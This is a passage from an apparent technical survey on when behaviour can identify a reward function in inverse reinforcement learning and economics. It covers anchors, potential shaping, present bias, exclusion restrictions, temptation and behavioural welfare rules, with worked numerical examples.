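| Every state has a value of 0 (logarithm of the policy) | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

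All five rows predict that the manager will replace exactly 10% of good engines and 50% of worn ones, so no amount of data from this depot could show that the anchor was wrong.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The choice of anchor doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better replacement policy for this depot, since every row gives the same policy of running every good engine and replacing every worn one. But it determines the answer if the observer wants to know whether wear bothers the manager. For that purpose, an anchor is a factual claim about the demonstrator in every state, and it needs support from outside the data, such as the depot's invoices.

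The data do determine one comparison between longer plans. Magnac and Thesmar compare two plans that make different choices now, but both choose the reference option in the next period and act as well as possible afterwards. In the depot, one plan runs the bus this month and the other replaces the engine, and both replace the engine next month. If the engine starts out good, the first plan is better by 3.65 in every row of the table. In the credit rows, part of that advantage is the credit for turning in a worn engine next month. The observer learns the total advantage of running the bus but not how much of it comes from each month.

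The coin-toss row illustrates a more general kind of anchor. The observer assumes that some known policy μ earns an expected reward of zero in every state. Averaging the formula for the reward over the actions of μ gives

V(s) = −σ Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + δE[V(s′)]

where the expectation now assumes that the demonstrator follows μ for one step. Because δ is less than 1, these equations have a single solution for V, and the rewards follow as before. An ordinary anchor is the special case in which μ always picks the same action. The assumption might suit an observer who measures rewards against an established routine, such as a hospital's standard protocol. But it sets the immediate reward of following that protocol to zero for a dying patient as well as for a healthy one, so it is no weaker than an anchor.

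### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer may be more willing to make a general claim about the reward function than to state the reward of an action in every state. In the depot, the observer only needs to assume that replacing an engine costs the same whether the engine is good or worn, without knowing how much. The only shaping that preserves this equality adds the same constant to every reward, so the observer can conclude that wear costs 2.2 a month, as in the first row.

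Economists often assume a *parametric form*, meaning a formula with a few unknown numbers in it. For instance, the cost of running a bus might rise in proportion to its mileage. This works if the formula rules out shaping, so that no other choice of the unknown numbers gives the same behaviour. Unlike an anchor, a formula can be inconsistent with the data if it has fewer unknowns than the policy has independent numbers. Passing this test gives the formula only limited support, because every reward function that differs from it by shaping also passes.

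Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a *state-only reward* fits the behaviour only if a single set of state values explains every log-odds in every state:

σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = δ(E[V(s′)|a] − E[V(s′)|b])

The manager fails this test. Running the bus always leads to a worn engine and replacing the engine always leads to a good one, so the right side is the same in both states. A manager who cared only about the engine's condition would replace good and worn engines equally often.

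When a state-only reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant if the demonstrator's actions have enough influence over what happens next. The exact condition is that no function of the state, apart from a constant, has the same expected value at the next step under every action. The condition fails for a nurse whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever they do, because their choices can't reveal how much they prefer days. If the outcome of every action is certain, the condition holds exactly when a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach both in one step from the same state.

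Adversarial IRL, a popular method, depends on this restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from a machine's, while the machine learns to fool it. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + δh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only the logarithm of the policy, the same information that the Hotz–Miller inversion provides. To resolve the ambiguity and make g the true reward, the method also needs a state-only reward, actions with deterministic outcomes, sufficiently connected states and an exact solution to the training problem.

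### Observing the same reward under different conditions

Restrictions on the reward function are hard to check, so another approach is to collect different data. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. A false reward function fits the first demonstrator only if it differs from the true one by shaping calculated with that demonstrator's discount factor and transition probabilities. It fits both only if the same difference is also shaping under the second demonstrator's discount factor and transition probabilities.

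The theorem identifies the reward function up to a constant if this can't happen. Let δ₁ and E₁ be the discount factor and the expectation for the first demonstrator, and δ₂ and E₂ those for the second. The required condition is that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ of the state satisfy

w₁(s) − δ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − δ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems *value-distinguishing*. There are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition will usually hold if the actions differ enough in their effects.

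The depot meets this condition for any two different discount factors. Suppose a second manager has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If replacement is worth 0 in both states, the benefit of replacing a worn engine comes later, from having a good one, so a less patient manager will do it less often. The model predicts that the second manager replaces a worn engine 37% of the time, instead of 50%. If the managers instead replace worn engines to get the credit of 2.2, the reward is immediate, and the share rises to 55%. The second manager's behaviour therefore shows which account is correct, without any assumption about the reward of a particular action.

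It instead assumes that the two managers want the same things. The observer must also know both discount factors. If the managers' rewards differ, the equations may have no solution, which would at least alert the observer, or they may have a solution that matches neither manager's rewards.

An observer can avoid comparing people by watching one person approach a deadline. A person plans differently with ten weeks left than with two, even if their rewards are the same. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, prove that these differences can identify the reward function up to a constant, provided that it doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward at the deadline. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the demonstrator can stay in the starting state, a deadline one step beyond the time needed to reach the most distant state is far enough away. Magnac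 and Thesmar found that a final date doesn't help, but their model allows rewards to change from one period to the next, so observations close to the deadline reveal little about earlier rewards.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose the environments can identify a state-only reward up to an added constant and a change of scale, even if the demonstrator never makes mistakes. For example, suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and will remain in whichever state they reach. The observer offers them a choice between B for certain and a gamble that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. One choice shows only which offer is better. But if the observer varies p and finds that the person switches to the gamble at 0.3, then B's reward lies 30% of the way from C's to A's. The scale stays unknown because someone who always takes the best option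 would act the same way if every reward were twice as large. With a softmax planner and a known σ, the frequency of mistakes determines the scale.

### How much variation is enough

Even when the reward function is identified, an observer may need an impractical amount of data to estimate it. In the depot, about 30 decisions about worn engines by the second manager would separate the forecasts of 37% and 55% by two standard errors. If the second manager's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the theorem would still apply, but the forecasts would be 49.7% and 50.1%, and the observer would need about 60,000 decisions.

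In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study this problem for competing firms. A firm's decision to enter a market depends on current profit, future prospects and what it expects its rivals to do. As with a single demonstrator, if the observer has only one set of transition probabilities, the number of independent changes to the payoffs that it can't detect equals the number of states. Observing more rival strategies doesn't help, because every observation depends on the same future prospects. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer therefore needs at least two sets of transition probabilities.

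The observer also needs to see rivals behave in enough different ways. If a rival always enters half the time, the firm's choices reflect only the average of its payoffs with and without the rival. With M states and B possible combinations of rival actions, the observer needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival strategies, rounded up. The smallest example has two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, which makes eight unknown payoffs. Three rival strategies under one set of transition probabilities yield six independent facts about these payoffs. A second set of transition probabilities yields a seventh, which leaves only a constant added to all eight payoffs unknown.

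Rival entry rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 formally count as three strategies, although they are almost the same. Liu and Lin show that when the rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring the effect of a single rival takes about a hundred times as much data. Measuring an effect that depends on two rivals acting together takes about ten thousand times as much. Adding more sets of transition probabilities does not avoid this increase.

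Data on American and Southwest Airlines show how serious the problem can be. On the routes where both carriers appear, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so there was little variation in its presence to learn from. Even the best-measured payoff difference involving the rival had a range of plausible values 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing that range to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much data.

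### Other demonstrators and other kinds of data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which changes to the reward function remain undetectable with demonstrators other than the softmax planner, and with people who compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. They distinguish two kinds of softmax demonstrator. A *maximum-entropy* demonstrator takes their own future noise into account when planning, as in the formulas above. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses each action noisily but plans as if they will act perfectly from the next step on.

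| Source of data | Changes to the reward r(s, a) that unlimited data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator who always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping |
| Maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping in which h is the same for every starting state |
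| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and in some environments much more |

The table leaves out rewards for steps that can't happen or that the demonstrator can't reach, because the data contain no information about them. The two softmax demonstrators leave the same ambiguity, so whether people anticipate their own mistakes doesn't affect what stays hidden. An optimal demonstrator reveals far less. If the depot manager replaced every worn engine and no good ones, an observer could not tell whether running a worn engine was slightly worse than replacing it or much worse.

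Comparisons of fragments reveal the most because shaping changes a fragment's total reward by an amount that depends on where the fragment starts and ends, which changes some of the comparisons. Over a whole trajectory, only the effect of the starting state remains. The advantage of fragments depends on people being able to judge them solely by the rewards they contain, and even to compare a single step with nothing. A rater who prefers one clip of a robot because it ends in a more promising position is judging more than those rewards, and an observer who ignored this would misread their answers.

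Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. A rater who never makes a mistake reveals only which fragment is better. A softmax rater makes fewer mistakes as the difference between the fragments grows, so the frequency of mistakes also shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. With many other kinds of noise, the frequency of mistakes would not reveal the size of the difference.

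## Separating present bias from preference with exclusion restrictions

Observers seldom know a demonstrator's planner completely. They may know its general form but not how strong a particular bias is. Economists have studied this situation in detail for *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to the present over all later times. They try to measure the bias and infer the reward function from the same choices.

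The economist Richard Thaler gave an example of present bias in 1981. Many people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would also rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. Both choices offer a second apple for one more day of waiting. Ordinary discounting can't explain the difference. It shrinks a reward by the same factor for every day of delay, so someone who takes the single apple today should also take the single apple in a year.

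### Present bias and self-knowledge

*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* explains such reversals by adding one number to the usual formula. A person who expects the rewards r₀ now, r₁ in the next period, r₂ in the one after, and so on, values them at

r₀ + β(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor and β is the *present-bias factor*, which is above 0 and at most 1. If β = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. If β = 0.4 and δ is close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 apples today, so one apple today is better. When both options are a year away, β multiplies both, so two apples are better than one.

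Treating β as an error is a normative assumption. It means judging the person's interests by the rewards discounted with δ alone.

People also differ in how well they know their own bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit of exercise, worth 30, comes one period later. Suppose someone has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Before joining, they value the plan at −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6, so it looks attractive. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so they would rather go home.

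A *naive* person doesn't expect this change of mind, so they buy the membership and never use it. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and doesn't join. A *partially naive* person knows they will be biased later but underestimates how much. Economists describe how biased a person expects to be later with a third number, β̃, which equals β for a sophisticated person and 1 for a naive one. In the gym example, anyone with β̃ above about 0.53 expects to exercise, so they join. None of these people exercises, although all of them would consider the plan well worth it without the bias.

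### Every degree of present bias fits the same choices

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies sophisticated demonstrators who choose with softmax noise over a fixed number of periods. The observer knows the choice and transition probabilities and assumes that an anchor action has a reward of zero in every state. Even so, for every present-bias factor β and discount factor δ, exactly one reward function fits the choices perfectly.

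The proof works backwards from the last period. Nothing follows the last choice, so the log-odds of each action against the anchor equal its reward. One period earlier, the log-odds of an action equal

r(s, a) + βδ × (how much more the action improves the next period than the anchor does)

The observer can pick any β and δ, calculate the second term from their results for the last period, and subtract it from the log-odds to get the reward. Repeating this step back to the first period gives the whole reward function. Abbring and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for decisions that continue indefinitely.

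Someone who rarely saves might therefore be strongly present-biased, or merely impatient, or have good uses for the money now.

### Changing the future while the present stays the same

Economists look for two states in which an action has the same reward now but leads to different future prospects. Assuming that the present reward is the same is called an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes the difference between the states from the reward function. A person who ignored the future would act the same in both states, so the size of any difference in behavior shows how much a person cares about the future.

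In the earlier choice between A (worth u now) and B (worth 2 later, with a weight of d), the log-odds of choosing A gave u − 2d = 1. Now the worth of B rises to 4 while the worth of A stays the same, and the share choosing A falls from 73% to 62%, which means log-odds of 0.5. The observer has two equations:

u − 2d = 1

u − 4d = 0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2d = 0.5, so d = 0.25 and u = 1.5. If later payoffs should get full weight, B was the better option from the start.

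All of this depends on A being worth the same in both situations. If A is instead worth u + e when B is worth 4, the same choices imply d = 0.25 + e/2 and u = 1.5 + e.

| Unnoticed change e in the worth of A | Weight d on later payoffs | Original worth u of A | Better option in the original choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | B, by 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | B, by 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | equal |
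| 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | A, by 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | A, by 1 |

The conclusion reverses once e exceeds 0.5. If e could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, the observer still couldn't rule out any weight between 0 and 1.

Such changes are easy to overlook. Suppose A is a free evening and B is the later benefit of studying, which doubles before final exams. Tired students may also value a free evening more then. An observer who missed this would underestimate d and think the students more short-sighted than they are.

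A third observation may not expose the mistake. If the worth of A is constant, the log-odds should be 0.75 when B is worth 3. But if the worth of A rises linearly with the worth of B, the log-odds are also 0.75, whatever the value of e. The observer needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the present reward didn't change.

### One restriction can leave several discount factors

Economists often argue informally that a variable affecting only future rewards reveals how much people discount. In one study of demand for game consoles, for example, the variable was the expected quality of future releases. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, examine this argument for people without present bias whose decisions continue indefinitely. They find that one exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of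 possible values, but in general not to a single value.

Several values of the discount factor δ can remain because a change in prospects may affect many later periods, each with a different weight. Suppose that choosing an action in one state, rather than in another, makes the next period better by 1 and the period after that worse by 1. The log-odds of choosing the action then differ between the two states by δ − δ². If the observed difference is 0.24, both δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.6 fit. A second restriction would usually rule out one of them. If no discount factor satisfied every restriction, at least one assumption would be false.

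A single restriction is enough if some action erases the effects of earlier choices. Replacing the engine in the bus depot does this, so the observer can compare plans that differ this month but both replace the engine next month. The equation then involves only one power of δ and has one solution. A single restriction is also enough in stopping problems, where one action ends the process.

Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that a different exclusion restriction identifies the discount factor uniquely. Their restriction holds constant the difference in value between two whole plans, whereas the informal arguments hold constant the present reward of one action. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied researchers often cite the older theorem to justify restrictions on present rewards, which it doesn't cover. Researchers studying housing, for instance, assumed that a neighbourhood's past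 amenities help predict its future but don't affect how pleasant it is now. That assumption concerns present rewards, so several discount factors may still fit the data.

Both approaches also rely on the softmax formula, or another known form of noise, to convert choice frequencies into values. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if the noise could have almost any distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 would fit the data.

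### Using three periods to separate β from δ

Present bias adds a second unknown, so the observer needs at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues use a three-period example to explain how these work. In each period, a sophisticated person chooses between an action and an anchor with a reward of zero. In each of the first two periods, the observer knows of two states in which the action has the same present reward but different consequences.

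In the second period, only one period remains, and the person gives it a weight of βδ. The observer can work out the value of reaching each state in the last period directly from the choices people make in that period. Suppose the action raises the expected value of the last period by 1 more in the first state than in the second. If the log-odds of choosing it are 0.4 higher in the first state, then βδ = 0.4. Any other restriction in the second period would only measure the same product, so it couldn't separate β from δ.

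In the first period, the person gives the second period a weight of βδ and the third a weight of βδ². They therefore think that the third period should count δ times as much as the second. When the second period arrives, they will give the third only βδ times as much weight as the present. This disagreement between the earlier and the later self is what allows the observer to separate β from δ. The log-odds in the first period differ between the two states by

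βδ × [F + βδG + (δ − βδ)H]

The observer can calculate F, G and H from the choice and transition probabilities. All three measure how much more the action improves the person's prospects in the first state than in the second. F concerns the second period, while G and H concern the third. G is calculated as if the person takes the anchor action in the second period, and H is calculated from their actual choices. Suppose that F = 1 and that G and H are both 0.5.

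| β | δ | Difference in log-odds, second period | Difference in log-odds, first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

All four people behave alike in the second period but differently in the first. If the observer sees a difference of 0.50 in the first period, the only solution is β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5.

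This works only if two *rank conditions* hold. The action must improve the last period by different amounts in the two states, or the second-period choices will contain no information about βδ. H must also be nonzero. Otherwise δ has no separate effect on the first equation, which then holds either for every δ or for none.

These conditions can fail even when the exclusion restriction is true. Abbring and colleagues consider households buying margarine, whose present reward from a brand depends on its price and on which brand they bought last. The current prices of rival brands don't affect that reward, but they help predict future prices, so they provide an exclusion restriction. If a household bought brand 1 last time, its loyalty stays the same whether it buys brand 1 again or buys no margarine. Choosing between these two options doesn't affect its future prospects, so its response to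 rival prices can't be used to identify how it discounts the future. But among the 120 combinations of prices and loyalty in the data, 3,400 pairs do meet the necessary condition.

An earlier analysis of the same households, which assumed no present bias, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Taken literally, this means a household gives margarine four weeks from now less than 3% of the weight it gives margarine today. Discounting this steep is hard to accept as a considered preference. It might reflect present bias, inattention to future prices or a false assumption elsewhere in the model.

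With more periods, the equations become longer but keep the same form. Each exclusion restriction gives a polynomial equation in βδ and δ, with coefficients that the observer can calculate from the data. If there are T periods and the restriction concerns period t, the degree of the polynomial is T − t. A theorem that Étienne Bézout published in 1764 limits how many solutions two such equations can share. For restrictions in periods t₁ and t₂, there are at most

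(T − t₁)(T − t₂)

pairs of β and δ, unless the two polynomials have a common factor. In the three-period example the limit is two, although only one solution exists. For decisions that continue indefinitely, the limit is the square of the number of states, or 14,400 for the margarine data. The true number may be much smaller, because the limit also counts solutions that make no sense as discount factors, and further restrictions can eliminate others.

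Each remaining pair of β and δ has its own reward function, so the restrictions reduce an infinite set of explanations to a finite one if the anchor is correct. If no pair solves the equations, the observer can reject the model.

### Formally identified but hard to estimate

Small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimates of β and δ. In the table above, strong ordinary impatience predicts a first-period difference of 0.48, and a present-bias factor of 0.8 predicts 0.50. Even an observer who knew βδ exactly would need about 80,000 choices in each state to separate these predictions by two standard errors. Measuring βδ as 0.41 instead of 0.40 would also change the estimate of β from 0.80 to 0.93.

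Abbring and colleagues ran simulations with six states, three periods, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both β and δ. They then drew 100 data sets of a million simulated people each. The estimates spread along the curve β = 0.4/δ, so the product βδ was fairly accurate but the separate values of β and δ were not. Fitting a model without present bias to the same kind of data gave an apparently precise discount factor of 0.40.

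That number predicts many choices well, but it can lead to the wrong advice. Suppose the person can have 0.9 now or 2 in the next period. They weight the later payoff by 0.4, which makes it worth 0.8, so they take the 0.9. Under the model without present bias, this is the right choice. If β = 0.8 is an error and the correct weight is 0.5, the later payoff is worth 1 and they should have waited.

The two factors are hard to separate because they have almost the same effect in these equations. Only the disagreement about the third period distinguishes them, and it has little influence on what people do in the first. Abbring and colleagues argue that observers should look more directly for preference reversals, like those in Thaler's apples. The three-period example also gives only indirect evidence of reversals, because if the observer assumes β = 1, one equation determines δ, and the only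 sign of present bias is that the other equation fails.

Even a visible reversal needs an assumption about rewards. Someone may take one apple today because they are unusually hungry today.

### A proof that did not show identification

In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2010) tried to identify all three numbers, β, δ and β̃, to learn why nearly a quarter of women did not have mammograms as advised. In their model, a mammogram has immediate drawbacks, mostly discomfort and worry, and may improve a woman's health and chances of survival over the next two years. One of their excluded variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. They assumed this affects the woman's future health but not how unpleasant she finds a mammogram.

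The estimates were about 0.72 for β and 0.99 for β̃, so the women seemed to be present-biased and almost entirely unaware of it. But the exclusion restriction may not hold, because a woman whose mother died young may find the examination more frightening. If fear made her less likely to go despite her higher risk, some of its effect would appear in the estimates as a lack of concern about the future.

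The version published in 2015 contained a proposition that all the parameters are "generically identified" if there are enough exclusion restrictions. Many later papers cited it. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019), Abbring and Daljord showed that the proposition implies nothing about whether the model is identified.

The proof started from a system with more equations than unknowns. A theorem from topology implies that such a system has no solution for almost all conceivable data. Fang and Wang reasoned that since the model had generated the data, the true parameters must be a solution, and therefore the only one. But every data set that the model can generate is an exception to the "almost all" in the theorem, which does not determine how many solutions exist in those cases.

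Two small examples by Abbring and Daljord make the mistake clear:

- In the first, there is one unknown, a, and the data are two numbers that both equal a. Almost all pairs of numbers are unequal and have no solution. The pairs that the model can generate are equal, and they reveal a.
- In the second, there are two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and the data are three numbers that all equal a₁ + a₂. Almost all triples again have no solution. The triples that the model can generate reveal the sum, but never a₁ or a₂ separately.

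The definition in the proof classifies both models as generically identified, although the first is always identified and the second never is. The second example closely resembles the problem with β and δ when all the restrictions concern the next-to-last period. Each restriction adds an equation, but β and δ enter every equation only as their product. Having more equations than unknowns therefore does not guarantee identification, and an observer has to examine what each equation depends on.

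The comment didn't prove that the mammography model is unidentified, and Abbring and colleagues later wrote that it might be identified. Abbring and Daljord described the case of partially naive people as an open question. That case is harder because people's choices depend on what they expect to do later. An observer can infer a sophisticated person's expectations from their later choices, because those expectations are correct, but a partially naive person expects to make choices that they never make, so a record of their behaviour doesn't contain those expectations.

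In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020) allow a population to contain people with and without present bias, and do not assume that the observer knows each person's type. Under their conditions, the data determine how common each type is and the preferences of people who are sophisticated or have no present bias. For naive and partially naive people, the data determine only a set of possible preferences. Using data on insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India, they estimated that about two-thirds of people were present-biased. The resulting underinvestment in nets cost people about four times the price of a net.

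### Learning from deadlines and past choices

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, follows people as they approach a known end date instead of looking for a special pair of states. If the rewards stay the same from period to period, changes in behaviour must come from having less time left. For a sophisticated person, these changes can identify β, δ and the rewards uniquely, given a known anchor. This requires eight periods of data if the state has three possible values, or four if there is also a second three-valued state variable that people's actions don't affect. Assuming constant rewards is itself a strong restriction, and it would fail for a worker whose job becomes more tiring with age.

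Daljord and two colleagues proved in 2019 that including a choice that ends the decision problem can make it possible to identify the weight people give to each future period, without assuming that the weights follow the β–δ formula or any other.

Past choices can also provide the variation an observer needs. In a standard model, swapping the order of two observed choices doesn't change the inferred rewards, as long as each choice stays with the state in which the person made it. *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) studies situations where earlier choices affect which options are available later.

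Suppose an employer offers a sabbatical to anyone who has worked full-time for the previous two years. This year, neither Ana nor Ben can take one. Ana worked full-time last year, so working full-time again will make her eligible next year. Ben was on sabbatical last year, so he will have to wait longer whatever he does. If both would otherwise find full-time work equally attractive, any difference in how often they choose it shows how much next year matters to them. The observer can read the employer's rules and doesn't have to guess how the two histories affect later options. But the observer still has to assume that the sabbatical didn't leave Ben better rested than Ana, since that could also affect how attractive he finds full-time work.

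Schiraldi and Levy prove that, for people without present bias, identification requires the available options to depend on at least the last two choices. If they depend only on the last one, the observer can fold the value of all future rewards into the present reward and explain the same behaviour with a discount factor of zero. Many economic models of switching costs have this problem because they include only the most recent choice. With a longer memory, the observer can recover the rewards of every action from the data up to a constant, without an anchor.

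Separating β from δ requires further conditions. Schiraldi and Levy's proof uses at least four options, and which ones are available must depend on the person's last three choices. One option must commit the person permanently from the next period on, and another must do so after a delay. Once a commitment takes effect, the person makes no further choices, so the observer doesn't have to work out how later selves would behave. Few ordinary data sets are likely to meet all these requirements, but a researcher could design an experiment that does.

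### Choosing to have fewer options later

A sophisticated person may lock their savings away so that they can't spend them next month. Abbring and colleagues consider such decisions a promising source of evidence, because the person gives up options without any immediate reward. Naive people see no need for commitments, so people who don't want them may still be biased. In many field experiments, people decide only once whether to accept a commitment. Schiraldi and Levy explain that one decision isn't enough to measure present bias, because a random influence could account for it.

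Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, analyses commitment with a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. A person first chooses a menu, perhaps by picking a restaurant, and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment value c(x), which is its worth without temptation, and a temptation value t(x). When the time comes to eat, the person chooses the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). Beforehand, they value a menu at

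max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where both maximums run over the items on the menu. The second term is the cost of facing the most tempting item, even if the person resists it.

Milli proves that later choices alone reveal nothing about how a person ranks items by commitment value. For any record of such choices, another pair of functions fits equally well and reverses that ranking. The reason is that choices depend only on the sum c + t, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. In the following example, both diners always choose salad over cake:

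| | c(salad) | t(salad) | c(cake) | t(cake) | Value of salad-only menu | Value of cake-only menu | Value of menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second diner | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two diners both order salad. One wants salad and has to resist the cake, while the other thinks cake would be the better choice but gives in to salad. We can tell them apart by asking in advance which menu each prefers, but not from their restaurant bills.

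Milli shows that comparisons between menus are enough to recover the whole ranking of menus. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but these have at most 55 different values, so the observer doesn't need to ask about every menu. For n items, the number of questions grows roughly as n² log n, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough. The method requires people to anticipate their temptations correctly and answer without noise. The observer must also assume that what people want before they are tempted is what they really want.

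Temptation is harder to infer than present bias because it can take a separate value for every item. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the same β for all future rewards, so a few well-chosen comparisons can identify it. This advantage disappears if people are more impatient about cake than about money.

### Correcting a bias that the observer already knows

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer who knows the bias exactly can learn about the reward function from behaviour. They allow any discount function, including hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some number k and often describes people better than ordinary discounting. They study softmax demonstrators who are naive, sophisticated or *resolute*. Resolute demonstrators stick to their original plan, so they would join the gym and exercise.

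For naive and sophisticated demonstrators, behaviour determines the reward function up to a form of potential shaping adapted to their discounting. When the demonstrator has no present bias, ordinary shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in the environment where the observer watched them. When the demonstrator has present bias, the adapted shaping can change the best policy in that environment once the observer corrects the discounting.

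The A/B example again shows why. Suppose the observer knows that the person gives later payoffs a weight of 0.25 and that A is worth 1.5. In one reward function, B gives nothing now and 2 later. In another, B gives 0.5 now and nothing later. The person values B at 0.5 in both cases, so they make the same choices under both. With full weight on later payoffs, B is better than A under the first reward function, where it is worth 2, but worse than A under the second, where it is worth 0.5.

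Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in tasks that end within a limited number of steps. It arises whenever the demonstrator's weight on the next period, relative to the present, differs from the correct one, provided that actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state. For every reward function, another then produces the same biased behaviour but has a different best policy under the correct discounting. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse one policy would be if the other reward function were true.

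The earlier calculations avoided this ambiguity by assuming that the whole payoff from B comes later. Abbring and colleagues avoid it with an anchor action. In the bus depot, where the manager had no present bias, even a wrong anchor led to the best replacement policy. If the manager is present-biased, a wrong anchor can cause a machine to "correct" decisions that were right, even when the machine is given the exact strength of the bias.

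## Using choices that change with irrelevant features of the situation

To measure present bias, economists hold the present reward fixed and vary what happens in the future. Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge people's interests when their choices are inconsistent, use a different exclusion restriction. They look for a *frame*, a feature of the situation that changes what people choose but not what is good for them. Common examples are the default option on a form and the order of a list. If the reward function is the same under two frames and a person's choices differ, the difference must come from the planner, but the observer still has to work out which choice was the mistake.

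### Counting only choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule. Option x counts as better than option y for a person only if they never choose y when x is available, in any frame the observer admits as evidence. If someone orders tea instead of coffee however the menu lists them, tea counts as better for that person. If they order whichever comes first, the rule doesn't rank the two drinks.

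The rule never produces a circular ranking, provided that the person would choose something from every set of options. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. A person offered all three would have to choose one, but the rule implies that they never choose an option when one ranked above it is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options must overrule at least one of the admitted choices.

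The more a person's choices conflict, the less we can learn from the rule about what is better for them. Suppose the most someone would pay for a box of chocolates varies between $8 and $20 depending on an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. The rule implies that buying is better for them at $5 and worse at $25, but it gives no answer between $8 and $20. If the number changed their limit by only a few cents, this gap would hardly matter. Bernheim and Rangel show that their rule approaches ordinary revealed preference as inconsistencies shrink, and they accept that it may rank very little when conflicts are severe.

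Critics object that the rule gives no answer where people most need one. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2015) point out that the rule can never rank two frames that lead a person to choose differently from the same options, because each choice contradicts the other. So the rule can't determine whether automatic pension enrolment is good for anyone whose decision it changes.

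An observer can infer more about what people prefer by excluding some of their choices as evidence. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and are hit by traffic from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard that choice because the visitors hadn't noticed the danger, and rely on choices people make when they are watching the traffic. To justify excluding a choice, Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence from psychology or neuroscience that the person misunderstood their options.

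Asking people which of their own choices to respect is less helpful. Someone may plan to save next month's pay and then spend it when it arrives. If we ask them beforehand which decision should count, they answer in the same situation in which they made the plan, so their answer can't show whether they judge better in advance or once they have the money.

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by people's choices rather than inferring a hidden reward function. Bernheim defends this approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, arguing that attempts to infer or measure well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties. But their rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, and a machine that has to choose for someone needs guidance on those pairs.

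### What two defaults reveal

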